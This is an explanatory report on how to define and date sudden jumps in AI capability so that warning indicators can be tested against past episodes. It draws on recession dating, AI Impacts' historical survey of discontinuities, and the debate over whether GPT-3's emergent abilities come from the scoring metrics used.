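# Defining and dating an AI capability jump for retrospective testing

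## What counts as a jump, and why a retrospective test depends on it

A capability jump is an advance in what artificial intelligence (AI) systems can do that goes well beyond what the earlier trend predicted. Governments, researchers and AI companies would like notice before the next jump, so they look for warning indicators, which are quantities that can be measured now and tend to change before a jump happens. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organization RAND of when AI might match people at most economically valuable work, identifies one candidate, the degree to which AI systems already speed up AI research. It also recommends monitoring that can detect discontinuities and does more than extend trends. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, lists early indicators of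 emerging capabilities among the things companies should consider when planning tests during a model's development.

A retrospective test checks whether an indicator moved before each of a set of past events. People test indicators this way because they can't check them against the future. The test needs a list of those events with a date for each, called the episode list. Without this list, they can't tell a good warning from a false alarm.

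### What economists learned from their own lists

Economists have tested recession indicators retrospectively for decades. *How Uncertain Is the Estimated Probability of a Future Recession?* (Crump and Gospodinov, 2025), a post on the New York Fed's blog Liberty Street Economics, plots the gap between ten-year and one-year interest rates on US government debt since the 1950s. The gap fell below zero before every recession and rarely did so without a recession following. Establishing this impressive record required someone to decide when each recession occurred.

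A committee of the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) dates US recessions. NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Procedure* explains that the committee looks for a significant decline in activity that spreads across the economy and lasts more than a few months, and that it applies no fixed formula. The financial press often prefers a simpler rule, two consecutive quarters of falling output. The 2001 recession does not count under that rule, so an analyst who uses it to test whether interest rates predict recessions gets a different set of test cases.

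The result of a retrospective test can also depend on whether it uses the date of an event or the date of its announcement. The NBER committee that dates U.S. recessions announced on December 1, 2008 that the economy had peaked in December 2007. A signal from spring 2008 therefore came after the peak but before the announcement. For turning points since 1980, the announcement has come 4 to 21 months after the event.

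In research on financial crises, the result of a retrospective test can depend on which list of crises is used. Širaňová and Zeleňák (2021), in *Outliers Do Matter*, compared the most prominent databases of banking and government debt crises and found that they agree fairly well if dates are allowed to differ by a year. Indicators that predict poorly mostly do so on every list. But results for the indicators that do seem to work often depend on a handful of crises that only one database includes, especially for banking crises. Širaňová and Zeleňák (2023), in *Every crisis does matter*, reached the same conclusion after adding another way of scoring the indicators. Partly for this reason, Lo Duca, Koban and colleagues (2017), in *A new database for financial crises in European countries*, combined an index of financial stress with the judgment of national and European authorities to produce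 precise crisis dates that others could use to calibrate their models.

AI has no committee of comparable standing to date its advances, and there are few candidate jumps. If an indicator moved before three of five episodes, its success rate is 60 percent. Excluding one of the two missed episodes because it doesn't meet a particular definition raises the rate to 75 percent, with no change in the indicator. This is a good reason to settle the definition before looking at how any indicator behaved.

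### Benchmarks, metrics and trends

Most measurements of AI start from a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking the answers. The metric is the score used to track progress. It could be the percentage of correct answers on one benchmark, a rating that players earn by beating each other, or an index that combines many benchmarks.

Percentage scores have a floor and a ceiling. Leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, according to Sarma and colleagues, so top scores bunch up near the maximum and no longer separate good systems from better ones. The bounds also make the relationship between capability and score nonlinear. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) treats a score as an S-shaped function of the gap between a system's capability and the benchmark's difficulty. A system scores 50% when the two are equal, and the curve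 flattens at both ends.

For example, suppose a system starts three units of capability below the benchmark's difficulty and gains one unit a year. On the standard S-curve, the logistic function, its yearly scores would be 5, 12, 27, 50, 73, 88 and 95 percent, with gains of 7, 15, 23, 23, 15 and 7 points. Anyone who has only the percentages would see a spurt in the middle and then a slowdown, although the system improved at the same pace throughout.

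The frontier is the best score any system has reached by a given date. If three successive models score 40, 35 and 46, the frontier is 40, 40 and 46, because a weaker model doesn't lower it. A frontier can cover the whole field or a single developer.

The prior trend is the line or curve that an analyst fits to earlier scores to predict the next ones. A linear trend adds the same amount every year, while an exponential trend grows by the same percentage. The difference matters a great deal when there are few scores. Suppose the scores in three successive years are 10, 20 and 40. A straight line from the first to the last rises by 15 a year and predicts 55 in the fourth year, while steady doubling predicts 80. A fourth score of 80 would be 25 points above the linear trend but exactly on the exponential one. Three points are too few to settle which trend is right. AI Impacts, a group that studies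 the long-run course of AI, leans toward the exponential curve in ambiguous cases and acknowledges in its guide, *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, that the choice is a judgment.

### Three patterns that people call a jump

The table shows three invented series. Each number is the frontier score for one year, on a metric with no ceiling. The three series are identical for the first four years, gaining 4 points a year.

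| Year | Steady trend | Level jump | Slope change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| 3 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| 4 | 22 | 22 | 22 |
| 5 | 26 | 36 | 30 |
| 6 | 30 | 40 | 38 |
| 7 | 34 | 44 | 46 |
| 8 | 38 | 48 | 54 |

A level jump is a one-off rise above the trend, after which progress continues at the old rate. In year 5 the score is 36 instead of the 26 expected from the trend. The series then gains 4 points a year again and stays permanently 10 points above the old trend.

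A slope change is a lasting change in the rate of progress. Here the yearly gain doubles from 4 to 8 points after year 4, so the slope ratio, the new rate divided by the old one, is 2. Year 4 is the breakpoint, the date at which the fitted trend may change its slope. In year 5 the series is only 4 points above the old trend, but the gap grows to 8, 12 and 16 points over the next three years, and by year 8 the series has overtaken the one with the level jump.

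The remaining pattern requires no change in the trend. Suppose a company will hand a certain job to an AI system only once the score reaches 32. The steady series crosses that bar in year 7, and the change looks sudden to the company because the system was no use for the job the year before. *AI can suddenly become dangerous despite gradual progress*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, makes this argument with an example from Andy Jones of the AI company Anthropic. Chess programs improved by about 50 points a year on the Elo scale, a rating based on wins and losses. A grandmaster in 2000 could expect to win 90 percent of games against a computer, and ten years later would lose 90 percent. These figures are not quite consistent, since by the usual Elo formula a 500-point change would take the grandmaster from 90 percent to about 34, not 10. Even so, a steady climb can turn a likely win into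 a likely loss within a few years.

Each pattern can occur without the others. The steady series crosses the bar at 32 without a level jump or a slope change. With the bar at 60, no series reaches it in eight years, although one contains a level jump and another a slope change.

Unlike the other two, a threshold crossing can be predicted from the earlier trend, so it does not by itself meet the definition of a capability jump. By year 4, a forecaster who knew the threshold could have extended the steady series and predicted the crossing in year 7, but nothing in those four years pointed to the level jump. If an episode list mixes crossings with level jumps, a trend line alone will score well as a "warning indicator" on the crossings, and the test will show little about whether it can warn of a break in the trend.

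Statisticians separate level jumps from slope changes with segmented regression, which fits one line before an event and another after it. The version in *The performance of interrupted time series designs*, a study of learning losses during the school closures of the COVID-19 pandemic, has this form:

Y = β0 + β1·T + β2·X + β3·T·X + error

Y is the score and T is time, counted from the event. X is 0 before the event and 1 after it. β0 is the level at T = 0, β1 is the slope before the event, β2 is the step, and β3 is the change in slope. If time is counted from year 4 and X is 1 from year 5 on, the level-jump series has a step of 10 and a slope change of 0, while the slope-change series has a step of 0 and a slope change of 4. *Time series analysis for psychological research* uses a model with the same four terms, which allows for a step and a slope change at once.

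The formula needs at least two measurements on each side of the event, since a single point has no slope. In year 5, with one new score of 36, nobody could know whether it was a one-off gain of 10 points or the first year of a much faster trend. The fit also depends on the date chosen for the event. Counting time from year 5 instead of year 4 gives the slope-change series a step of 4 as well as a slope change of 4, from the same eight numbers.

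Often nobody knows the date of the break beforehand, so the method has to estimate that too. Ho and colleagues tested this on simulated data in which capability sped up in a chosen year. They fitted a line with one breakpoint to the frontier models and counted an acceleration as detected if the slope ratio passed a cut-off. With moderate noise and all models speeding up, they could detect a doubling of the pace within two to three months. On simulated data with no acceleration, the procedure still detected one 38 percent of the time on average. They recommend it for flagging cases that deserve a closer look, which seems right, because a slope change supported only by the fit is weak grounds for adding an episode to the list.

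### The four choices

Anyone who builds a list of AI episodes has to choose a measure, a metric, a prior trend and a date. Each of the eight cases below isolates one or two of these choices.

The measure is the quantity used to express the size of a jump. In year 5 the level-jump series lies 10 points above its trend. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (artificial general intelligence) expresses size in years of earlier progress, dividing the gain by the old yearly rate and then subtracting the time that passed. This gives 2.5 years for the level-jump series and one year for the slope-change series. A rule that requires at least two years therefore admits the level jump and rejects the slope change, while a rule that requires a slope ratio of at least 1.5 does the reverse. The findings of AI Impacts' historical survey of technologies and the apparent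 speed-up of AI progress in 2024 both depend on the measure used.

Choosing a metric is hard because one invention can affect many of them. In an example from AI Impacts, a new cotton gin might change the cotton ginned per worker per day, the cost of ginned cotton and the number of injuries, and there is no reason for these to jump together. In AI, a narrow metric may show a jump where a broad one does not. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), specific capabilities can emerge unpredictably while overall performance improves steadily, though researchers disagree about how unpredictable these leaps are. The choice of metric is the main issue for GPT-3, OpenAI's language model, and for the time horizon, a measure from the research organization METR that rates a model by how long the tasks it can complete take people.

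The size of a jump depends on the prior trend's scope as well as its shape, because the trend can cover one developer or the whole field. If a developer's own best scores run 12, 16 and 20 and its next model scores 34 when a rival has already reached 32, the jump is large against the developer's own trend, but the frontier of the field has moved by only 2 points. Scope is the question for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. For AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, the dispute is over which earlier results make up the trend.

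An AI system has at least three possible dates. Suppose a company's staff start using a model in January, the company publishes the results in March, and outsiders get access in June. An indicator that moves in April leads the release by two months, but lags the announcement by one month and the first internal use by three. OpenAI's o3 is the test case here. The crisis researchers could handle such gaps by letting their dates differ by a year, but that is a large margin in a field where a leading benchmark may be saturated within two years.

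## AI Impacts: measuring a jump in years of earlier progress

From 2015 to 2020, AI Impacts collected cases of abrupt progress from the history of technology, including ships, explosives and superconductors. The group wanted a baseline, because if jumps are rare elsewhere, that is some reason to expect few in AI. It measured each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate, so that cases as different as a bridge and a telegraph cable could be compared.

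### The calculation

A researcher starts with a metric that has a usable record, such as the longest bridge span in the world, and lists the best known value at each date. For each new value, the size of the jump is

J = (m1 − m0) / r − (t1 − t0)

Here m1 is the new value, reached at time t1, and m0 is the previous value, reached at t0. The earlier yearly rate is r = (m0 − ms) / (t0 − ts), where ms and ts are the value and date at the start of the period the researcher takes as the trend.

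AI Impacts gives an example in round numbers. The last record, set five years ago, was 600 units, and the metric had been rising by 2 units a year. A new device now reaches 800. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the old rate, and five years have passed since the last record, so the jump is 95 years.

If the trend is exponential, the same formula applies to the logarithms of the values. Suppose a metric rises from 100 to 400 in twenty years and reaches 800 two years later. On a linear trend of 15 units a year, the last rise equals about 27 years of progress. Subtracting the two years that passed leaves a jump of about 25 years. On an exponential trend, the metric doubles every ten years, so the last doubling equals ten years of progress and the jump is 8 years. An exponential trend gives a smaller jump for any rising series, because steady percentage growth adds more units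 every year. By treating ambiguous curves as exponential, the group makes it harder for an event to qualify.

The size of a jump in years can depend heavily on the curve fitted to earlier progress. The steamship Great Eastern of 1858 weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) puts it around 400 years ahead of trend, using British Royal Navy warships as a proxy because a record of all ships was missing. But the warships' growth was more like a hyperbola, a curve that rises towards infinity at a fixed date. If that curve is the trend, the jump shrinks to 11 or 13 years. Nuño Sempere's *Discontinuous Progress*, an independent estimate, uses the ship's length instead of its weight or tonnage and gets about 40 years.

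### The rules that decide cases

AI Impacts calculates r as the average rate of progress between two points, without fitting a line through the values in between, so one odd value at either end can distort it. The researchers accept this because they have already chosen a period over which progress looked steady.

Because the measure subtracts the years that passed, catching up after a stall does not count as a jump. If a metric stands still for a century and then makes all of the expected progress at once, the jump is zero. This requires a series that lists only new records. Suppose a metric climbs from 0 by 2 units a year, stalls at 20 in year 10 and reaches 42 in year 21. Measured from the last record, the gain is worth 11 years of progress at the old rate, and 11 years have passed, so there is no jump. If the series has an entry for every year, the previous value is from year 20, and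 the same event counts as a jump of 10 years at the old rate, or 21 years if the average rate includes the stall.

When progress speeds up, the researchers keep the old trend after one surprising value. After two in a row, they start a new, faster trend at the third point. In the slope-change series of the previous section, where the yearly gain doubles from 4 points to 8, the formula gives a jump of 1 year, then 0.6 years, then none. With yearly data, a lasting speed-up produces a ten-year jump only if the first year's gain is at least eleven times the old one.

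Measuring a jump in years of earlier progress can hide a sharp change in the rate of progress. Around the arrival of jet-propelled cars, the land speed record's rate of improvement rose from 1.8 to 164 miles per hour per year. Yet AI Impacts' summary page *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in April 2020) finds no ten-year jump against a single linear trend through all the records. When the records are split into several shorter trends, they contain jumps of 12, 13, 25 and 13 years. Grace counted 15 trends with a sharp change in the rate of progress, and in 14 of them at least one change coincided with a jump, though she describes this as a quick observation that needs checking.

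AI Impacts doesn't assess a value with fewer than two predecessors, because there is no earlier trend to compare it with. It also excludes steps from zero to one, because its measure would count the first scooter of any brand, for example, as infinitely many years of progress. Both exclusions affect AI, where a developer may be the first to do a task or may report a result on a benchmark that is only a few months old.

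Jumps of 10 to 100 years count as moderate and longer ones as large. A researcher then judges, without a formula, whether each jump is "robust", meaning a clear departure from an established trend. The trend must be established because sparse or noisy data should leave people unsure where the next value will fall, so a value off the line is not very surprising.

When a date is uncertain, the researchers use the latest possible year, so they enter progress known only to have happened between 2010 and 2015 under 2015. This is cautious for measuring a jump, but in a retrospective test it can make a warning indicator look better than it was. An indicator that moved in 2013 would seem to have given two years' notice, even though the event may have happened in 2011.

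### What the survey found

AI Impacts investigated 38 trends in about 21 areas (Grace's post opens with 37). It counted 88 jumps of at least ten years, including 39 large ones. It judged only 20 of the 88 jumps, and 14 of the 39 large ones, to be robust.

The 88 jumps come from 63 events, because one event can produce several jumps. The first non-stop transatlantic flight, in 1919, broke the trend for both passengers and military payloads. Ten of the events were large and robust: the Pyramid of Djoser, the Great Eastern, the first two transatlantic telegraph cables, the Paris Gun, the 1919 flight, the George Washington Bridge, nuclear weapons, the first intercontinental missile and the superconductor YBa2Cu3O7. An episode list for AI should also count events rather than jumps, or a model that does well on six benchmarks will be counted as six episodes.

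AI Impacts says it was looking for jumps, so it treats its frequencies as a loose upper bound for similar trends. It collected about ninety suggestions, partly through Facebook, Quora and a bounty, and searched Google Images for abrupt-looking graphs. Some fifty suggestions remained unexamined or unfinished. Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32 percent, contained a large robust jump. Even in this sample, 18 trends had no jump of ten years.

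The number of jumps varied greatly with the type of metric. Sixteen trends tracked a single feature of a product, such as the size of a ship, and had 73 of the 88 jumps. Six trends tracked something closer to the product's purpose, such as cotton ginned per person per day, and had two. The sample is too uneven to establish a general rule, but the difference is a reason to be wary of an episode that shows up only on a narrow benchmark.

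Some of the jumps were foreseeable from other data. Aeroplanes had been getting faster for years, but they could not set a transatlantic speed record until their range reached about 1,600 miles. Grace estimates that if the Wright brothers' first plane had been able to cross the ocean in 1903, it would have been only about six years of progress ahead of the liners. By 1919 planes were so much faster than ships that the record jumped by centuries of earlier progress. Grace similarly argues that anyone tracking the rise in rocket speeds could have forecast that missile delivery times would fall sharply once rockets had the range. Steady progress on one metric can therefore lead to a jump on another, and a warning indicator ought to track the steadily improving metric.

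### Objections to the survey

Sempere objected to both the selection and the label "robust". His *A prior for technological discontinuities* starts from 50 technologies on a Wikipedia list, which was presumably not compiled with jumps in mind. He read about each one and judged whether its progress had been discontinuous. He found 19 that had a discontinuity, 13 that might have had one and 18 that probably didn't. He called 12 of the discontinuities big, which is 24 percent of the 50 technologies. If a third of those 12 proved large and robust on closer study, the figure would be 8 percent.

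Sempere thinks the robustness test excludes real jumps that have poor data, such as the fall in book prices after the printing press. AI Impacts agrees that prices fell sharply but considers the longer trend too ambiguous to establish a jump. Sempere's complaint seems fair for a general estimate of how often technologies jump. It matters less for a list of episodes, because without a clear earlier trend, an event's size is unclear, and often its date is too.

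A commenter who had worked on the AI Impacts survey replied that its 32 percent is the share of already promising candidates that turned out to be large and robust, while Sempere's figure is closer to the share of all technologies that look promising in the first place. The survey had covered eight of Sempere's 50 technologies, and three of the eight contained jumps, all large and robust. Sempere pointed out that eight cases can't settle much, because two jumps and three jumps would be about equally likely if the true rate were 32 percent.

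Another commenter rejected the whole exercise, arguing that with enough archival work and hindsight, anyone can find a variable on which an event looks continuous. The commenter thought a better test was whether the event was abrupt for the people who had to respond to it, and asked whether progress in large ships was continuous for the Aztecs. Sempere replied that he had not smoothed over jumps in this way. He had counted radar as a jump, even though engineers went through several poor versions during the Second World War, because progress was unusually fast and the effectiveness of German submarines fell sharply.

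The commenter is right that a smooth graph drawn afterwards doesn't help people who were caught off guard. But surprise is hard to date and differs between groups, so a retrospective test can name the group whose warning it is testing and list the effects on that group separately from breaks in the trend.

### The verdicts on chess and AlexNet

Only two of the 38 trends concern AI, and neither contains a ten-year jump. *Historic trends in chess AI* uses the ratings of the Swedish Chess Computer Association (SSDF), which plays programs against each other on standard hardware. The best rating rose along a fairly straight line between 1984 and 2018, and the largest departure was a four-year jump in 2008. An earlier AI Impacts page dates what appears to be the same jump to 2007 and puts it at a bit over five years.

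Part of that jump came from hardware, because the SSDF moved some programs to much faster computers at about the time that a strong new program, Rybka 3, took the lead. The average program on the list gained 120 points, roughly the amount by which the SSDF's jump exceeded the jumps on other rating lists. At 50 points a year, the rate in Andy Jones's chess example, 120 points equal 2.4 years of progress, so without them the jump would be about a year and a half.

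The most famous event in computer chess is the 1997 win by IBM's Deep Blue over the world champion, Garry Kasparov, but the rating series has no ten-year jump in that year or any other. Chess computers improved steadily, and by 1997 one was good enough to beat the champion.

AlexNet is a neural network that won the 2012 ImageNet competition, in which programs label photographs. It mislabelled 16.4 percent of them, while no other team had got below 25 percent. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* finds a jump equal to only 3 years of earlier progress when measured by the error rate, 4 years by its logarithm and 6 years by its reciprocal (one divided by the error rate). The group tried the last two because a raw error rate is unlikely to fall in a straight line. Cutting it from 50 to 49 percent should be easier than cutting it from 2 to 1 percent.

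The best error rates in the two earlier contests were 28.2 percent in 2010 and 25.8 percent in 2011. Putting these into the formula reproduces the group's figures and shows how much they depend on a single year of earlier progress. The last column of the table gives the result if the best team of 2011 had only cut the error rate to 27.2 percent.

| Metric | Jump with AlexNet at 16.4% | Jump with AlexNet at 15.3% | Jump if the 2011 best had been 27.2% |
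|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 2.9 years | 3.4 years | 9.8 years |
| Logarithm of error rate | 4.1 years | 4.9 years | 13.0 years |
| Reciprocal of error rate | 5.7 years | 7.1 years | 17.6 years |

The middle column uses the error rate that AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* gives for the same system, which changes the results little. But if the 2011 result had been 1.4 points worse, AlexNet would have been a moderate jump on two of the three metrics. AI Impacts calls the shape of the earlier curve "entirely ambiguous". On the existing record, AlexNet was not a ten-year jump, but two contests are very little to base a trend on.

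### Why a ten-year bar excludes almost everything in AI

A ten-year jump, modest for cathedrals, is very large for AI. At 50 rating points a year, a ten-year jump in chess within a single year would take a gain of 550 points, the expected 50 plus another ten years' worth. By the standard Elo formula, the new program would score about 96 percent against the previous year's champion.

A ten-year jump can be impossible on a benchmark scored as a percentage, because scores cannot exceed 100. Suppose the best system scores 40 percent and the top score has been rising by 20 points a year. A new system can add at most 60 points, so even a perfect score the next day would be a jump of just under three years. A ten-year jump from 40 percent is possible only if earlier progress was slower than 6 points a year. Scores on leading benchmarks rarely rise that slowly, because the benchmarks often saturate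 within two years.

The same calculation applies to spending, as an exchange under Sempere's post shows. One commenter argued that a jump can come from a sudden rise in investment, and that nobody had ruled out a secret project on the scale of the Manhattan Project. Another replied that such a project might cost about $1 trillion, 10,000 times the roughly $100 million cost of the largest AI projects at the time. The computing power (compute) behind the largest AI systems had been growing fast enough to increase by that factor in slightly under four years. The second commenter concluded that the project would not count as a large jump by AI Impacts' method, and probably not as a small one either.

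This was meant to show that a jump from investment was unlikely, but it also shows how high the ten-year bar is. Growth of 10,000 times in just under four years is a little more than tenfold a year, so a ten-year jump would require compute to rise more than ten-billion-fold in one step. If cost rose in proportion, a $100 million project would become one of a billion billion dollars, roughly ten thousand times the yearly output of the world economy. Under this rule, a secret trillion-dollar project would pass as normal progress, so it can't be the right rule for a list of events that people would want to be warned about.

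The jumps people argue about today are far smaller. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis of Claude Mythos Preview, estimates that the model's gain over two months equaled six to nine months of earlier progress. By AI Impacts' formula, that is a jump of four to seven months.

One remedy is to divide the size of a jump by the length of the record before it. YBa2Cu3O7 was 140 years ahead of its trend in 1987, when the record of superconductors went back 76 years, so the jump was 1.8 times as long as the record. AlexNet's jump of 3 to 6 years followed one year of recorded progress, so it was 3 to 6 times as long as the record. On this measure AlexNet outranks YBa2Cu3O7, one of the ten large robust events in the survey. However, a very short record inflates the ratio, and most records in AI are short.

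A simpler option is to lower the threshold to two years. AlexNet then qualifies on all three metrics. The 2008 chess jump also qualifies, but only if the effect of faster computers is included. Without it, the jump is about a year and a half of earlier progress. AI Impacts' method gives no reason to choose two years over one or three.

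## GPT-3 and emergent abilities: when the scoring rule makes the jump

Many tests of language models give no credit for an answer that is nearly right, so a model can improve steadily while its score stays close to zero, and then seem to gain an ability all at once. GPT-3, which OpenAI published in 2020, is the best-known case. A chess rating, by contrast, rises a little with every improvement in play.

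OpenAI trained GPT-3 in several sizes, measured by the number of parameters, the adjustable values that training sets. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collects cases from GPT-3 and other model families in which small models failed a task completely and large ones did not. It calls an ability emergent if small models lack it and larger ones have it.

On a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, the smaller GPT-3 models scored close to zero, and the score rose sharply at 13 billion parameters. Only the largest model, with 175 billion parameters, could add four- or five-digit numbers. The pattern was the same on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, where models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing and models with 70 to 280 billion did much better. Wei and colleagues concluded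 that nobody could have predicted these abilities by extrapolating from the smaller models' results.

"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" already raised the possibility that the scoring rule played a part. Exact match, which gives credit only when the whole answer is right, can hide gradual gains on long answers. The paper examined six tasks from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 benchmarks by many contributors, using cross-entropy loss, which is lower the more probability a model gives to the right answer. The loss improved even among small models whose scores stayed near chance. But the paper considered this explanation incomplete, because abilities also appeared suddenly on multiple-choice tests, which don't require long answers.

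### The arithmetic of exact match

A language model writes its answer in tokens, which are chunks of text such as a word, part of a word or a digit. Suppose an answer has L tokens and the model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of getting two tokens right is p × p, and the chance of getting the whole answer right is

exact match = p^L

A model that gets each token right half the time will get a ten-token answer right about once in 1,000 attempts.

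A small gain in per-token accuracy p raises the score by about L·p^(L−1) times that gain. For ten tokens (L = 10), this multiplier is about 0.02 when p is 0.5 and about 3.9 when p is 0.9, so the same gain adds almost 200 times as much to the score of the stronger model.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, used this formula to explain the sudden jumps. They started from scaling laws, which show that a model's loss falls smoothly as the model grows. They write the loss per token as (N/c)^α, where N is the number of parameters, c is a positive constant and α is negative. The probability of a right token is then p = exp(−(N/c)^α), which climbs gradually towards 1. Exact match on an answer of L tokens is p^L, so on a long answer it stays near zero over a wide range of model sizes and then rises sharply. The expected number of wrong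 tokens, by contrast, is about L(1 − p), which falls linearly as p rises.

The tokens aren't independent, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge. If a model's mistakes cluster in the same answers, exact-match accuracy will be higher than p^L and will climb less steeply.

Multiple-choice tests need a different explanation, because the answer is a single choice. The usual rule gives one point if the model puts the highest probability on the right option and nothing otherwise. Suppose the probability of the right option, out of four, rises from 22 percent to 24, 26 and 28 across four models, while the other three options share the rest equally. The first two models are scored wrong and the last two right, although the probability rose by two points each time. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, gives the general form as A = P(Z > τ), where the reported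 ability A is the probability that a continuous score Z exceeds a threshold τ.

The score on a whole test jumps this way only if many of its questions cross their thresholds at about the same model size. If the questions vary a lot in difficulty, they cross at different sizes and the total score climbs gradually. The threshold explanation is therefore weaker for a broad exam like MMLU than for a single type of arithmetic problem.

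### Five yearly models

To see how exact match affects an episode list, suppose a developer releases one model a year, and per-token accuracy rises by 0.1 each time. Each test answer is ten tokens long.

| Year | Per-token accuracy | Expected wrong tokens out of ten | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 5 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 4 | 0.006 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 3 | 0.028 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 2 | 0.107 |
| 5 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.349 |

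Per-token accuracy and the number of wrong tokens each improve by a constant amount every year, so neither shows a jump. Exact match rose by an average of 0.035 a year over the first four models, then by 0.241 in the next year. That gain equals 6.8 years of progress at the earlier rate. Subtracting the one year that passed, as AI Impacts' formula does, gives a jump of 5.8 years.

With an exponential trend, the jump disappears. The exact-match score grew nearly fivefold a year up to year 4, which predicts 0.51 for year 5. The model scored 0.349, about a quarter of a year behind the trend.

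The length of the answer changes the result a great deal on the linear trend and not at all on the exponential one.

| Tokens in the answer | Jump against a linear trend | Jump against an exponential trend |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 years | −0.25 years |
| 5 | 1.7 years | −0.25 years |
| 10 | 5.8 years | −0.25 years |
| 20 | 27.6 years | −0.25 years |

The last column is constant because log(p^L) = L log p, so L multiplies both the latest gain and the earlier yearly rate, and cancels. Against the linear trend, lengthening the answer to 14 tokens is enough to produce a jump that passes AI Impacts' ten-year bar, with no change in the models. None of these jumps would count if ambiguous curves were treated as exponential, as AI Impacts usually does.

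But the exponential curve is also wrong here, because it predicts an exact-match score of about 2.5 for year 6, and no score can exceed 1. Extending the per-token record in year 4 would have given 0.9 for year 5, and raising that to the tenth power would have predicted the year 5 score exactly. The apparent jump is therefore closer to a threshold crossing than to a break in the trend.

### How the 2023 paper tested the explanation

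For the arithmetic test, Schaeffer and colleagues used the four GPT-3 models that OpenAI offered to outside users in March 2023, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied pairs of two-digit numbers and added pairs of four-digit numbers, with two worked examples in each prompt. When the answers had four or five digits and were scored by exact match, the ability seemed to appear suddenly as the models got larger. The researchers then scored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to add, delete or replace to correct the answer, and found that performance improved smoothly with model size.

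They also checked whether the small models really scored zero, since a test of 100 questions is too small to measure a success rate of one in 1,000. After generating more questions, they found that all four models beat chance even under exact match, and that accuracy fell with answer length roughly as p^L predicts. Because there were only four models, with a 26-fold gap in size between the two largest, even a fairly gradual curve could look like a step.

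Too few questions could also affect which trend an analyst fits in the invented example above. On a 100-question test, the models of years 1 and 2 would both score zero about half the time. A zero has no logarithm, so the analyst could not fit an exponential trend through those scores and might use the straight line instead, which gives the large jump.

The second test was a survey of BIG-Bench, in which at most five of 39 metrics showed any sign of emergence. In a list of emergent abilities that Wei had compiled by hand, more than 92 percent appeared under two scoring rules, exact match and the multiple-choice rule. This is suggestive, but interpreting it requires knowing how much of BIG-Bench uses those two rules. If they score most of the benchmark, most sudden gains will appear under them whatever the cause.

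Schaeffer and colleagues then rescored multiple-choice tasks on which LaMDA, a Google model family, had shown sudden gains. The sudden gains disappeared when they used the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the probabilities a model gives to the options and the correct answer, so lower is better.

Finally, they tried to create jumps where nobody had reported any. They trained small networks to compress and rebuild photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they counted only the images with an error below a fixed cutoff, the ability seemed to appear suddenly. The same thing happened with networks that classified handwritten characters when they had to get several right in a row to score a point.

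The vision test shows that a harsh metric can produce a jump, but not that harsh metrics produced the jumps in language models. The arithmetic test comes closest to showing that, because it rescores the same answers with a different metric.

The paper also warns that, with so many tasks, metrics and model families, some curves will look like jumps by chance. It puts the number of combinations at around a million, although its own figures of 220 tasks, 40 metrics and 10 families multiply to 88,000. The point holds with either number. A list of episodes made by picking the sharpest curves from hundreds of benchmarks has the same weakness.

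The May 2023 preprint called the choice of metric "likely wholly responsible" for emergent abilities, while the conference version calls it possibly responsible for some of them. Both versions state that the paper does not rule out real emergent abilities in language models.

### Abilities that stay sharp on smoother scores

In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Wei replied that smooth improvement on some tasks does not imply smooth improvement on all. In transliteration from the phonetic alphabet, even cross-entropy loss has a large kink. Several BIG-Bench metrics that give partial credit also rise sharply at the same model size as exact match does.

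*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) is the most direct challenge to the LaMDA test. On a question with four options, a model that always puts its full confidence in option A has an average Brier score of 1.5, while a model that gives each option 25 percent scores 0.75. Lower scores are better, so the second model looks twice as good, even though both are guessing. An improvement from 1.5 towards 0.75 shows only that a model has become less confident in its guesses. Du and colleagues suspect that the 2023 paper divided its Brier scores by the number of options. If it did, only the largest LaMDA model beat guessing on the four tasks the paper displayed.

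This seems a good objection to the Brier score, and it weakens the part of the 2023 paper on multiple-choice tests. It does not affect the arithmetic results, which use edit distance.

Du and colleagues also trained more than 30 models of their own and tested them on 12 datasets. They plotted scores against pre-training loss, a model's average error in predicting its training text, instead of against model size. On eight datasets, performance improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, two sets of exam questions and two of maths word problems, models stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2. The two exam datasets also showed this threshold on smooth metrics. Du and colleagues therefore define an ability as emergent if models with a higher loss lack it and models with a lower loss have it.

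Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, likewise found that sudden gains remained on MMLU and a common-sense test when they scored models by probability. They describe the pattern with a formula:

performance = A · max(E − loss, 0) + B

B is the score from guessing, E is the loss at which the ability appears, and A is how quickly performance improves after that. The curve is flat until E and then rises in a straight line. In this report's terms, that is a slope change with its breakpoint at E and no level jump. The curves of Du and colleagues have a similar shape, since performance climbs gradually once the loss is below 2.2.

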